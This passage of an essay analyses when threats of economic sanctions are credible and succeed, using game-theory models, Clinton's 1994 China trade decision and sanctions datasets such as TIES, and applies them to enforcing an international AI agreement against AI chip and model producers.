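Lacy and Niou illustrate the game with an American threat to end China's most-favoured-nation status, which gave China the same low tariffs that the United States charged most of its trading partners. The status had to be renewed every year, and losing it would have raised tariffs on much of what China sold to Americans.

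During the 1992 election campaign, Bill Clinton accused President Bush of "coddling" the rulers in Beijing, who had crushed the Tiananmen Square protests three years before. On 28 May 1993, Clinton renewed China's trade status for a year but issued an executive order tying the next renewal to human rights. The Heritage Foundation's *Ending the Confusion in U.S. China Policy*, a critical paper from a conservative think tank, describes the order as an attempt to preserve trade with China while using it as leverage. China had until June 1994 to improve. According to the paper, the conditions covered emigration, prison-made goods, the treatment of prisoners, Tibet and foreign radio broadcasts.

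China mostly refused. The British newspaper *The Independent* reported in 1994 that Beijing had made clear it would not concede under pressure. It did take some steps. In *The President's News Conference* (1994, Public Papers of the Presidents), Clinton listed the release of some prominent dissidents, the first information about Tibetan prisoners, a settlement of the outstanding emigration cases and an agreement on handling disputes over prison labour. But his secretary of state, Warren Christopher, had concluded that China fell short of "overall significant progress", and Clinton agreed.

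That left Clinton at the third move. At the same news conference, on 26 May 1994, he renewed the status and ended its link to human rights. He kept the existing Tiananmen sanctions and banned imports of Chinese munitions, mainly guns and ammunition.

His reasons closely match the terms of the example. Exports to China were worth over $8 billion a year and supported more than 150,000 American jobs, and Washington wanted Chinese help over North Korea's nuclear programme, so sanctions would have hurt the United States a great deal. No other country had joined the threat, which made sanctions less likely to work. He also thought that Chinese leaders would hesitate to take even a step they considered right if it looked like a surrender to outside pressure. That makes the target less willing to comply, and concern for reputation has much the same effect in Drezner's argument.

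China had more trade to lose than the United States. It sold about $31 billion of goods to the United States, nearly four times what it bought, according to The Independent. But the size of the threatened loss could not make up for Beijing's doubts that Clinton would carry out the threat, and he gave Beijing good reason to doubt him. His national security adviser, Anthony Lake, told reporters that Clinton had decided "some weeks ago" to drop the link between trade and human rights, according to a briefing transcript kept by The American Presidency Project.

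The case fits the model imperfectly in two ways. In Lacy and Niou's model, the target either complies or refuses, but China did a little of what Washington asked. Beijing may have valued those steps for themselves, or may have chosen them to help Clinton justify his retreat. The model also fixes at the start whether the sender is resolute, but Clinton may have been resolute in May 1993 and irresolute a year later, since he claimed that circumstances had changed, above all in Korea. Because he never imposed the sanctions, nobody learned whether China was resilient.

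When Clinton backed down, the first reporter to speak asked whether he was "bowing to big business", and the next used his old phrase about coddling tyrants against him. But the opposition was in no position to exploit the retreat. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, issued a press release the same day, *Extending MFN to China Is the Right Thing* (Dole, 1994), which praised the decision while mocking the "face-saving conditions" attached to it. A president who can expect that sort of response from the opposition has little to fear from backing down, and a foreign government can see that.

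### Tying hands

A sender in this position can try to make its threat believable by changing its own costs. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) writes that leaders can either tie their hands, by creating a cost they will bear only if they fail to follow through, or sink costs, by incurring them in advance, whatever happens later.

Leaders usually tie their hands with a public commitment, because voters or legislators may punish a leader who breaks one. Fearon calls this punishment an audience cost. In the running example, it would have to raise the cost of backing down from 10 to more than 20. If it raised that cost to 25, the test would give 0.2 × 100 + 25 = 45, which is above 40. The threat would then be genuine, and a target that can see the audience cost should set p at 1 and, if it is compliant, concede.

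A believable threat isn't always worth making, though. If the target refuses, the sender imposes sanctions and expects to lose 20, whereas a bluffer backs down and loses 10. To break even, the sender needs at least a one-in-six chance that the target will concede, compared with one in eleven for a bluff. If a refusal would convince the sender that the target is resilient, the 0.2 drops to zero. The sender would then prefer sanctions only if it would lose more than 40 by backing down, and it would need at least a two-in-seven chance of concession to break even.

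A sender that isn't confident of winning may sensibly prefer an unconvincing threat to a binding one. This seems to be the hardest problem for anyone who hopes to enforce an AI agreement with strong public pledges. A pledge makes the threat of sanctions more credible, but it also makes a government bear the harm of sanctions that fail.

Fearon reaches a different conclusion from Lacy and Niou about bluffing. In the equilibria of his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. The running example fixes the penalty for backing down at 10 for every sender, which is low enough that a sender might risk bluffing. Fearon's leaders choose the size of the penalty themselves. A serious leader would choose one large enough to commit them to following through, so a smaller one reveals a bluff.

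### Sinking costs

A cost already paid doesn't change the choice between imposing sanctions and backing down. In the running example, a sender that has spent 50 in advance still loses 20 more by imposing sanctions after a refusal and only 10 more by backing down, so it backs down. The spending is evidence of what kind of sender it is, because a bluffer would not find it worthwhile.

If half of all targets would concede to a threat they believed, the irresolute sender, with its stake of 100, could expect 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 from being believed. It would not give up more than that in advance. A sender with a stake of 200 is resolute, since 0.2 × 200 + 10 = 50 is above 40. If believed, it expects 0.5 × 200 = 100 from the half of targets that concede and breaks even on sanctions against the rest (0.2 × 200 − 40 = 0). The resolute sender would therefore give up 50 to be believed, and the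 irresolute one would not. A target that sees a sender take this loss can infer which type it faces.

A sender that sinks costs bears them even if the target gives in at once, whereas a sender that ties its hands bears audience costs only if it backs down. This is one reason Fearon expects leaders to prefer tying their hands when they can.

In practice the two often occur together. Slantchev argues that military mobilisation does both, since a government spends money on it and then finds it harder to withdraw. Preparing for sanctions also lowers the cost of the sanctions themselves. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Rationalizing the Use of Economic Sanctions*, treat such preparation as the economic counterpart of arming. Governments can subsidise industries that give them control of critical goods, and they need customs officers and financial monitoring to enforce any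 sanction. If importing states spent enough on substitutes to cut the cost of boycotting a central AI producer from 40 to 25, the test would become 30 against 25, and the threat would be genuine without anyone having to trust a signal.

Felbermayr and colleagues point out that targets can prepare as well, by finding other suppliers or stockpiling. A target that cuts its total loss from 100 to 70 concedes only if p is above about 0.86.

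Spending of this kind resembles reducible costs, a signal that Kai Quek added to Fearon's two. The sender pays these costs early but recovers part of them if it carries out the threat, as with a chip factory that is worth its cost only once imports stop. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* reports experiments in which every type of signal could improve credibility when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

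### Whether audiences punish retreat

Audience costs are hard to observe because leaders who expect heavy punishment for retreating avoid making threats they might have to abandon. Researchers have therefore turned to survey experiments, the first of which Michael Tomz reported in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). Respondents read about a foreign crisis in which the president either stayed out or threatened to act and then did nothing. They disapproved more of the president who had made the threat. The gap appeared under a wide range of conditions, grew with the level of escalation and was especially clear among politically active people.

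The finding seems to hold outside the United States. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues repeated four well-known experiments, including one on audience costs, in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, and found that the results generalised well (*The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, 2024). But they tested whether the effects ran in the predicted direction, and credibility depends on how large the effects are.

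In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager makes this objection to Tomz's study, which showed that audience costs exist but did not compare them with the cost of going to war. In the running example, an audience cost of 15 would be real and would show up in a survey, but the threat would still be empty because 0.2 × 100 + 15 = 35, which is less than 40. Trager's two experiments measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war, to allow this comparison.

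Leaders can also reduce the punishment for backing down by justifying it. *Is There a Trump Effect?* reports an experiment from the 2016 presidential transition in which Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for backing down. This helps the theory because it suggests that partisanship doesn't cancel the punishment. But the punishment was smaller when the president, whether Trump or Barack Obama, justified backing down as in America's interest, and even Democrats accepted this from Trump. Clinton had used the same justification in 1994. A government that abandoned an AI boycott could easily use it too, by pointing to the hospitals and firms that depended on the boycotted models.

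Evidence from actual sanctions is more mixed. In *Success of economic sanctions threats*, Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021) used data on sanctions and threats from 1945 to 2005 to test three explanations together: the expected cost to the target, uncertainty about the sender and audience costs. Their clearest finding was that threats worked better when the threatened sanctions would cost the target more. Democratic senders' threats became more effective relative to the sanctions they imposed, as the audience-cost explanation would predict.

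However, democracy is a rough proxy for audience costs. Walentek and colleagues cite research suggesting that democratic leaders pick weak targets because voters like success, and they acknowledge that authoritarian leaders can face domestic audiences too. Their main result agrees with the running example in one respect: a higher cost to the target lowers the p at which it concedes.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that governments mostly avoid tying their hands, because a binding commitment could drag them into a war they don't want. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language flexible enough to let a signatory stay out of an ally's war, and that states prefer to sink costs when they want to look serious. He also disputes that states deliberately run risks of accidental war. Sanctions that may escalate beyond anyone's control are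 a possible economic counterpart to that tactic.

Reiter's claim is about commitments to fight, and he allows that governments will accept less flexibility where a mistake would do less harm. A government can lift sanctions, so it might bind itself to them more readily than to a war. Clinton bound himself only loosely. He had made the link to human rights by executive order and could undo it himself, as he confirmed when a reporter asked whether he needed Congress to act. A statute would have been harder to escape, though Congress often gives presidents a waiver in sanctions laws.

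## Why imposed sanctions look weaker than threatened ones

Bill Clinton's threat against China's trade status failed and the Ford administration's threats against South Korea worked, but neither administration imposed the sanctions. A list that covers only imposed sanctions therefore leaves out both cases. Published success rates overstate how well sanctions work if such lists mostly omit failures, and understate it if they mostly omit successes.

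### How the successes disappear

In the threat game, targets that would give in to sanctions usually give in to a believable threat, so senders impose sanctions mostly on the targets least likely to yield. Studies of imposed sanctions can therefore be expected to miss successes. This is a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when the cases researchers can study differ systematically from the ones they miss.

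Suppose senders threaten to sanction 100 governments, 40 of which would give in to sanctions (the numbers are invented). Of those 40, 32 believe the threat and concede at once, while eight think it is a bluff. The senders then impose sanctions on the 68 that refused, and the eight that doubted the threat give in. The policy has worked on 40 of the 100 governments, but a researcher who counted only imposed sanctions would find eight successes in 68 cases, or 12 percent.

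Drezner's 2003 article compares several models of sanctions. If both sides knew everything and could split any demand, every threat would succeed and nobody would impose sanctions. To explain why sanctions happen, theorists add an obstacle, such as an indivisible demand or uncertainty about the other side's resolve. All of these models predict that targets concede more often when threatened than after sanctions begin.

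In rival theories, governments impose sanctions to punish, to satisfy voters or to protect a favoured industry, so they gain nothing until the sanctions are in force. Drezner could therefore test the selection argument by looking for threats that ended without sanctions. If he found few of them, or if they succeeded no more often than imposed sanctions, the argument would be wrong.

Threats that never led to sanctions are hard to find in security disputes. A target does not want to advertise that it gave way, and a sender may want to hide a retreat or spare an ally embarrassment. Only five of the 116 cases in the 1990 dataset of Hufbauer and colleagues ended at the threat stage, though they scored four of those five as complete successes. A later version of the dataset lists five cases of Russia imposing sanctions in the 1990s, with a success rate of 40 percent. Drezner found 39 Russian threats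 or sanctions in the same period, with a success rate of 59 percent.

### Drezner's 195 disputes

Drezner studied disputes in which American law requires officials to announce their threats, using three datasets that other scholars had compiled. The first covers trade barriers under the Section 301 procedure from 1975 to 1994. The second covers threats since 1988 to withdraw trade preferences from developing countries that violated basic labour standards, and the third covers environmental rules since the mid-1970s. In the trade and environmental cases, a concession counted as significant only if the target changed its laws and enforced them. In the labour cases, it counted only if the American government and independent organisations recorded a real change in the target's behaviour.

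| Issue | Ended at the threat stage | Sanctions imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 successes in 71 (56%) | 5 in 15 (33%) |
| Labour standards | 15 in 26 (58%) | 0 in 7 |
| Environment | 35 in 38 (92%) | 20 in 38 (53%) |
| Total | 90 in 135 (66.7%) | 25 in 60 (41.7%) |

Across the three areas, 69 percent of the disputes ended without sanctions. The difference in success rates is highly significant overall and for labour and the environment, but it just misses significance at the 10 percent level for trade.

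The comparison slightly overstates how well threats work. A dispute can end at the threat stage because the target concedes, or because the sender gives up or settles for a token change. If American officials had imposed sanctions after every unsatisfactory answer, all the disputes that ended earlier would have been successes by definition. A better way to measure the bias from looking only at imposed sanctions is to compare them with all attempts. The United States won significant concessions in 115 of the 195 disputes, or 59 percent, which is 17 percentage points higher than the success rate for imposed sanctions alone.

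The sanctions also worked better than one would expect from the simplest version of the argument. Threats alone won a significant concession in 90 of the 195 disputes, or 46 percent. Officials then imposed sanctions in 60 disputes, and 42 percent of those targets gave in, although these were supposed to be the hard cases. In the environmental disputes, sanctions succeeded slightly more often than threats, at 53 percent against 46. Drezner's explanation comes from Elizabeth DeSombre, who compiled the environmental cases. Many of those targets changed course within days of the sanctions, once they realised that Washington had not been bluffing.

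### Whether tuna and tariffs resemble security disputes

Pape and others object that sanctions over trade and regulation belong in a separate category. They argue that the stakes are lower and that a dispute over fishing nets, for example, is unlikely to lead to force. They also argue that governments in such disputes care only about getting richer, whereas in security disputes they also worry about becoming weaker than a rival.

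Drezner answers each point. At least six statistical studies had found that military threats or military power did not significantly help sanctions succeed, and one had found a negative effect. The stakes in most security cases are modest, since most demands in the standard dataset are for limited policy changes. A demand to rewrite domestic law can affect a government's sovereignty as directly as a complaint about human rights, and Beijing used much the same language about sovereignty when the United States pressed it over copyright as when it was pressed over prisoners. As for wealth, the United States has used Section 301 to improve its position against economic rivals as well as to increase its own trade.

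Drezner also argues that the objection would not matter even if it were true, because higher stakes should lower the success rate of threats and imposed sanctions alike, and the successes should still come early. This argument holds only if governments bargain the same way in security disputes as in his cases, which he assumes. But his cases follow an official procedure that turns a complaint into a threat and then into a sanction, and most security disputes have no such procedure. A target that can see the procedure moving has better reason to believe the threat, so his results may overstate how often an improvised threat over a security matter would work.

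### Threats in the TIES dataset

A broader test needed a dataset that recorded threats of every kind. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) describes the current version of one such dataset, TIES. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of its 1,412 cases and only threatened them in the other 567. Nearly half of the cases, 672, are purely trade disputes.

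The researchers searched newspapers and news digests for possible cases, wrote a summary of each and had coders work from the summaries. Their rules shape the results:

- The sender must want the target to change a policy, so trade restrictions adopted for purely domestic economic reasons do not count.
- A threat can be vague. It need only raise the possibility of sanctions and identify the offending behaviour, and it can come from a single legislator as well as from a president.
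- Each target makes a separate case. American threats against countries that had joined the International Criminal Court account for 71 cases, or 5 percent of the dataset, although they belong to one campaign.
- If a sender makes a threat and the news never mentions it again, the case ends a year later.
- A standing law that threatens sanctions for some future act does not create a case against every country in the world. A case begins only when a country breaks the rule.

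Morgan and colleagues count 384 successes under a strict definition, in which the target must give in fully or partly. That is 27 percent of all cases, or 37.5 percent of the 1,024 with a known outcome. If negotiated settlements also count, the total rises to 576, or 41 percent of all cases and 56 percent of those with a known outcome. They expected that most of these successes might have come at the threat stage, but only 262 did, and the other 314 came after sanctions were imposed.

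Morgan and Kobayashi later analyzed 625 threats for which TIES had complete enough information. Under the strict definition of success, 134 succeeded before senders imposed any sanctions. Of the 491 that failed, senders carried out 285, and 93 of those sanctions succeeded. The table below compares these figures with Drezner's.

| Cases | Ended without sanctions | Sanctions imposed | All attempts |
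|---|---|---|---|
| Drezner's American disputes | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) | 115 of 195 (59%) |
| TIES threats, strict definition | 134 of 340 (39%) | 93 of 285 (33%) | 227 of 625 (36%) |
| All TIES cases, settlements included | 262 of 567 (46%) | 314 of 845 (37%) | 576 of 1,412 (41%) |

Imposed sanctions succeed less often than threats in every row, as the selection argument predicts. But leaving out the threats lowers the measured success rate by only about four percentage points in TIES, compared with 17 in Drezner's disputes. Much of the difference probably comes from the coding rules. TIES counts a senator's angry remark that leads to nothing as a failed threat, while Drezner's cases had passed through an official process. News reports also leave out the quiet successes that made security disputes hard to study. In about a quarter of the TIES cases, the coders found no threat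 before the sanctions, but Morgan and Kobayashi think the senders had probably made one in private.

These numbers make it hard to argue that sanctions are a strong tool whose successes researchers missed. On the strict definition, threats alone worked about one time in five, and coercion as a whole a little more than one time in three. The overall rate is close to the 34 percent that Hufbauer and colleagues found for imposed sanctions, though they defined success differently.

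### Cost, information and commitment

The theory also implies that some threats should work better than others. In their analysis of TIES, Walentek and colleagues found the clearest support for the role of the target's cost. They also estimated the size of that effect and identified when threats did better than imposed sanctions.

The measure of cost was the TIES coders' rating of the target's expected loss as minor, major or severe. Among 280 threats that ended without sanctions, each step up this scale multiplied the odds of success by almost six. The measure of uncertainty about the sender was the number of links in the shortest chain of alliances between the two states, so a direct ally is one link away and an ally's ally is two. Neither the length of this chain nor the sender's level of democracy, a proxy for audience costs, predicted whether a threat worked.

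The length of the chain of alliances between sender and target affected how threats compared with imposed sanctions, as did democracy. Between direct allies, threats that ended without sanctions succeeded more often than imposed sanctions. As the chain grew longer, imposed sanctions became more successful than threats. The alliance result fits Drezner's claim that allies concede more easily, and it suggests that many of their concessions are missing from lists of imposed sanctions. Walentek and colleagues suggest that allies may be better at understanding each other, or may have more private channels for making a threat convincing.

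The result for cost fits the selection argument less well. Walentek and colleagues found that a higher expected cost raised the success of threats and imposed sanctions by about the same amount. Under the selection argument, severe sanctions should fail when imposed, because the threat would already have persuaded every target that could be persuaded. Walentek and colleagues suggest that a target may resist even a severe threat because it hopes that businesses in the sender's country will get the sanctions watered down.

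### Whether the two sides pay attention to each other

Threats can work better than sanctions even if governments do not reason as the models describe. Morgan and Kobayashi therefore tested the reasoning itself, using six predictions from a model in which the sender cannot tell a weak target, which would give in to sanctions, from a tough one.

The least obvious prediction is that senders should carry out fewer threats when the sanctions would hurt the target more. In the running example, a weak target concedes once the chance of sanctions reaches 0.6, but a chance of 0.4 is enough if the sanctions would do more damage. A harsher sanction can therefore make weak targets concede even if the sender uses it less often.

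| Prediction | What Morgan and Kobayashi found |
|---|---|
| Threats work better when sanctions would cost the sender little | Some support, which faded when they added control variables |
| Threats work better when the issue matters more to the sender | The opposite |
| Senders carry out fewer threats when the target would lose a lot | The opposite |
| Senders carry out more threats when the issue matters more to the target | No clear effect |
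| Imposed sanctions work better when they cost the sender a lot | No clear effect, or the opposite |
| Imposed sanctions work better when the issue matters less to the sender | Weak support in some versions |

The results stayed much the same when trade disputes were removed, when settlements were counted as successes, and when the estimates were corrected for how one stage of a dispute affects which cases reach the next.

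Some of the failures may come from crude measures. Morgan and Kobayashi treat an issue as important to the sender if it concerns military action, territory or the supply of weapons, but these are also the issues on which a target is least willing to yield. A threat over territory could fail because the demand is hard to accept, even if the target has judged the sender's resolve correctly. Still, a theory about two governments judging each other's costs should have had more success than this.

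Morgan and Kobayashi conclude that the theory is wrong about how sanctions work. A government imposes sanctions by passing a law that its companies may obey, evade or ignore, and companies on both sides then look for other trading partners. If a sanction stops $3 million of trade a year, the target bears a one-time cost while its companies adjust, rather than losing $3 million every year until it gives in. A target might therefore prefer conceding to being sanctioned, but still hold out in case the sender enforces the law badly. Once it has adjusted, it may see no reason to concede.

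On this account, imposed sanctions disappoint partly because the targets that remain after a threat are the stubborn ones, and partly because those targets adjust once sanctions begin, which reduces the pressure on them. The two explanations lead to different advice. If selection is the whole explanation, a sender loses little leverage by carrying out its threat. If adjustment also matters, the sender has its best chance before the sanctions start and perhaps for a few months afterwards. Against a central AI producer, the time needed to adjust would vary greatly with the measure. A boycott of American chips might not give the senders much leverage for long, since Nvidia could sell scarce chips to other buyers. A refusal to sell extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines would keep up the pressure for much longer, because ASML is their only commercial supplier.

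### Threats since 2005

In July 2026 the TIES project's page, *Initiation of Sanctions Cases, 1945-2005*, still listed the version of the data that ends in 2005. Morgan and colleagues had meant to extend it to 2010, but they found little information on recent cases, many of which were unresolved.

Weber and Schneider (2022), in *Post-Cold War sanctioning by the EU, the UN, and the US*, go ten years further with EUSANCT, a dataset that merges and updates TIES and other collections. It covers 326 threatened and imposed sanctions from 1989 to 2015, though the University of Konstanz's project page, *EUSANCT*, gives 325. They found that neither the use of sanctions nor their overall success had grown over the period, and that the EU and the UN appeared more successful than the United States, the most active sender.

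That ranking may reflect a selection effect. The United States and China can each veto Security Council measures, so the UN's record contains no sanctions against them. The UN's targets are therefore easier as a group than those of a government that can threaten any country.

The Global Sanctions Data Base is larger and more recent, but it records only sanctions that senders imposed. VoxEU's *Global Sanctions Data Base* describes an update that added 75 new cases from 2016 to 2019 and 306 that earlier versions had missed. Anyone who used it to judge how well sanctions work would run into the problem TIES was built to solve. None of these collections covers threats made after 2015, so they provide no evidence on threats over advanced chips or AI models in the years since.

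### Threats that nobody makes

A dataset of threats also omits relevant cases. Drezner notes in his 2003 article that a sender may consider sanctions but say nothing because it expects to fail. Counting only the threats that governments make would then overstate how well coercion works. He also notes that a government may drop a plan because it expects sanctions, and omitting these unrecorded successes would have the opposite effect.

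In the invented example, 40 of 100 threats led to a concession. Suppose that in another 60 disputes the sender wanted a change but made no threat because it expected to be refused. Counting those disputes lowers the success rate to 40 in 160, or 25 percent. Suppose also that 40 governments quietly gave up something they knew would bring sanctions. Counting them as well raises the rate to 80 in 200, or 40 percent. Neither group leaves a record that coders could find, so nobody knows which is larger.

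When carrying out a threat would badly hurt the sender, the disputes in which it never makes the threat are probably the bigger problem. If everyone can see that the sanctions would hurt the sender too much, its best choice is not to threaten them.

The TIES figures fit this. Its coders rated the sender's expected cost in 875 cases on a scale from 1 (minor) to 3 (severe), and Walentek and colleagues report an average of 1.056, so at most about 49 cases can have been rated above minor. Senders almost never threatened sanctions that would have hurt them much, at least in cases that reporters noticed. The success rates therefore come overwhelmingly from threats of sanctions with a low expected cost to the sender.

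Morgan and Kobayashi offer a partial look at the disputes that never reached the threat stage. To correct for selection, they examined every pairing of a possible sender and target in every year from 1945 to 2005, more than 846,000 in all, to see which produced a threat. Threats were more likely when the sender was rich, when the two states were close together or in a military dispute, and when their alliances differed. The last result supports the half of the sanctions paradox that is hardest to test, that governments threaten friends less often. But senders were also more likely to threaten states they depended on for trade, which seems to contradict the idea that high costs deter threats. Trade gives two governments more to quarrel about and more to withhold, and a sender can often threaten only a small part of it, so the total volume of trade is a poor guide to what a particular sanction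 would cost.

This may also be why major powers are targeted so often. The United States is the most frequent target in TIES, with 103 cases, and China has about 45. Governments are willing to threaten the strongest economies, but few of these threats can have resembled a cut-off of American chips, since many of the dataset's cases are trade disputes and the senders expected low costs.

Drezner's one example of a successful threat against a superpower also probably cost the United States little. In 1990 the George H. W. Bush administration tied its approval of a trade agreement with the Soviet Union to Mikhail Gorbachev's promise not to use force in Lithuania. Washington was holding back a new benefit and did not have to break off trade that American companies already relied on.

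These statistics would miss the effect of a sanctions clause in an AI agreement for a different reason. The clause would be a standing threat, so under the TIES rules a producer that kept to the limits for ten years would generate no cases. If it then broke them once and the other parties did nothing, the coders would record a single failure. Researchers could do better by using the agreement's inspection reports to count every year of compliance and every violation, including those that no government threatened to punish.

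## Imposing sanctions to protect a reputation

If the parties to an AI agreement let the first violation pass, producers may doubt their next threat as well. A government can therefore have a reason to impose sanctions it expects to fail. Critics of Clinton's retreat over China's trade status worried about this loss of credibility. *Reputations in Economic Coercion* (Kleinberg 2008) quotes the economist Rudi Dornbusch, who wrote in 1996 that the world assumed the United States was unwilling to back its interests.

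In the running example, an audience cost made the threat credible by raising the sender's loss from backing down from 10 to 25. Reputation can have the same effect, with the punishment coming from foreign governments instead of voters. Suppose a retreat would embolden later targets, and the sender values the concessions it would lose at 15. It would then rather impose sanctions than back down, although the sanctions are no more likely to work.

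The argument needs four premises:

1. Other governments notice what the sender did.
2. They use it to predict what the sender will do next.
3. They apply that prediction to themselves, although they are different states with different disputes.
4. The later concessions are worth more to the sender than the extra cost of sanctions now.

### The chain store

Economists study this reasoning with a game that Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 and the rival 1. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing. It seems sensible for the chain to fight the first few entrants to deter the rest.

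Selten showed that a chain store can't deter rivals by starting price wars if everyone knows the payoffs and reasons carefully. In the last of its twenty towns, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the rival enters because it knows this. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't change what happens in the twentieth, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Selten called the result a paradox because he found the argument for deterrence more convincing than his own proof.

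In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, resolved the paradox by making rivals slightly unsure what the chain prefers. Suppose the rivals think there is a 1 percent chance that the chain prefers price wars. An ordinary chain would now fight an early entrant, because sharing the market even once would show that it was ordinary and bring in every later rival. Rivals expect this and stay out of the first 14 towns. In the last six they start to test the chain, which fights only some of the time.

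In the sanctions version, each town is a dispute, entering is defying a threat, and a price war is imposing sanctions. Imposing sanctions to protect a reputation then makes sense only if observers are unsure what the sender prefers and many disputes still lie ahead. Real people seem to build reputations under weaker conditions than the theory implies. Laboratory subjects playing a simple version of the game built reputations for toughness even when they faced only four opponents, and opponents who had seen a player back down were more likely to challenge.

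### Whether other governments watch

CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank on security policy, holds that American sanctions sometimes have their greatest impact through what they signal about Washington's next steps. Researchers have had trouble detecting this effect. Venteicher (2009), in *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, examined how American relations with other states changed after the United States sanctioned one of them. He treated states in the target's region and governments known to abuse their citizens' rights as the likely observers, and found no direct evidence that either group responded. He acknowledged that his data might be too crude, or that the observers might have understood the message and ignored it.

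In *Taking the cue*, Peterson (2014) got better results from a narrower test of whether abusive regimes treated their own citizens differently after the United States sanctioned another government over human rights. Using data from 1976 to 2000, he found that leaders improved their practices, or at least avoided getting worse, when they had reason to see themselves as similar to the target.

Peterson (2021), in *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences*, then looked at exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. After the Cold War, other countries sold fewer of these goods to states that the United States had sanctioned over matters such as nuclear proliferation or terrorism. He thinks governments enforce their export controls more strictly and firms become wary of the trade. This is good evidence that others pay attention to the sanctions,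 but weaker evidence about reputation, because an exporter may only fear American penalties on that particular sale.

The boldest claim concerns nuclear weapons. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat credible, sanctions have failed to stop nuclear programmes already under way but have deterred states from starting new ones. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. Other things also changed after 1980, and the laws themselves may have deterred states that never studied how Washington treated others. The profile also reports that countries more dependent on the United States were more likely to abstain. A central AI producer might therefore learn little from seeing sanctions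 hurt a dependent state.

### What a sender's record predicts

Kleinberg ran the most direct test of whether a sender's past affects its present threats. She used 275 cases from the TIES data that began between 1971 and 2000, in which 30 senders threatened 72 targets. She measured each sender's record as the share of its earlier defied threats that it had carried out, regardless of target or issue. A sender with no history started at 0.5. The target gave in or settled in 92 cases, the sender imposed sanctions in 98, and the sender dropped the threat in 85.

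Her model gives the following chances that a threat succeeds without sanctions. Trade dependence and military advantage each change by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely cases vary.

| Case | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| Typical sender, record of 0.685, vague threat | 28.7% |
| Record rises to 0.859 | 38.1% |
| Threat spells out both the demand and the punishment | 44.0% |
| Sender depends more on trade with the target | 22.4% |
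| Sender has a larger military advantage | 18.1% |

The effect of the record remained when Kleinberg separated outright concessions from settlements and when she accounted for the United States being the sender in over half the cases. The effect was substantial, but a clearer threat helped more, and writing one costs much less than imposing sanctions.

Some of Kleinberg's other results fit the reputation argument poorly. A sender's record against the same target had no detectable effect, even among pairs of states with several disputes. She suggests that most targets may have had too few dealings with a given sender to learn much from them. In 133 disputes over trade and economic policy, a record of enforcing such threats was associated with fewer concessions once she controlled for the sender's general record. She suggests that targets may see a habitual trade sanctioner as protectionist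 and expect the tariffs whether or not they concede.

If governments learn from past behaviour, they should learn most from the cases closest to their own, but Kleinberg found something nearer the opposite. The general record may partly reflect a lasting trait of the sender, such as care in choosing which threats to make. A sender couldn't acquire that trait by imposing one more round of sanctions.

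In *Sending a Message*, a 2013 article on American threats from 1971 to 2000, Peterson looked at recent behaviour rather than the whole record. He found strong evidence that targets were less likely to give in if the United States had recently backed down against someone else, and somewhat weaker evidence that they were more likely to give in if it had recently imposed sanctions. A government unsure of its resolve can avoid the harm of backing down by making no threat.

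Both studies are also limited because senders in the TIES data almost never expected the sanctions to cost them much, and a government's record of imposing low-cost sanctions does not show that it would carry out a threat to impose costly ones.

### Mercer, Press and the replies

The political scientists Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press doubt that backing down in the past does much to damage a state's credibility. Press studied crises in the 1930s and the Cold War and argues that leaders judge a threat by the opponent's current power and interests. Mercer argues that people tend to explain behaviour they dislike by the other side's character, and behaviour they welcome by its circumstances. An adversary welcomes a sender's retreat, so it attributes the retreat to circumstances rather than weakness. A disappointed ally is more likely to blame the sender's character. If Mercer is right, a coalition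 that backed away from sanctioning China over AI would lose little credibility in Beijing, but its members might stop relying on one another.

The question entered public debate in 2013, when President Obama considered punishing Syria for using chemical weapons. In *Fighting for Credibility*, Harvey and Mitton describe the strategy as partly a message to officials in Iran and North Korea. Many scholars, including Drezner, disputed the reasoning.

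Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued in War on the Rocks that if carrying out threats built a useful reputation, American threats should have become more effective as the United States carried out more of them. In crises where the United States made a compellent threat, one demanding that the target stop or undo something, she found that targets conceded 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent afterwards. Selection effects may distort this comparison, because a sender with a fearsome reputation may get its way before any crisis begins and be left with the most stubborn opponents.

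Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, object that the sceptics present a false choice between reputation and interests, because observers may infer a state's interests partly from its past behaviour. A leader who says "they care too much about this to back down" could be relying on that behaviour without mentioning it. The argument seems logically sound to me, though it makes the sceptics' position harder to test with diplomatic records.

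Chamberlain replied in War on the Rocks that their data measure whether a state won or lost an earlier dispute, not whether others thought it willing to risk war. The difference matters because a state that loses may attract challengers by looking weak, however determined it was.

*Domestic Sources of International Reputation* reports growing agreement among scholars that reputations exist and that they attach to both states and leaders. It also suggests that observers draw on surprisingly remote evidence, including how leaders handle domestic disputes. Soviet officials told visiting Americans how impressed they were by Ronald Reagan's dismissal of striking air traffic controllers. If leaders have reputations of their own, though, a state may lose some of the reputation it gained from sanctions when it elects a new leader.

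### What one retreat costs

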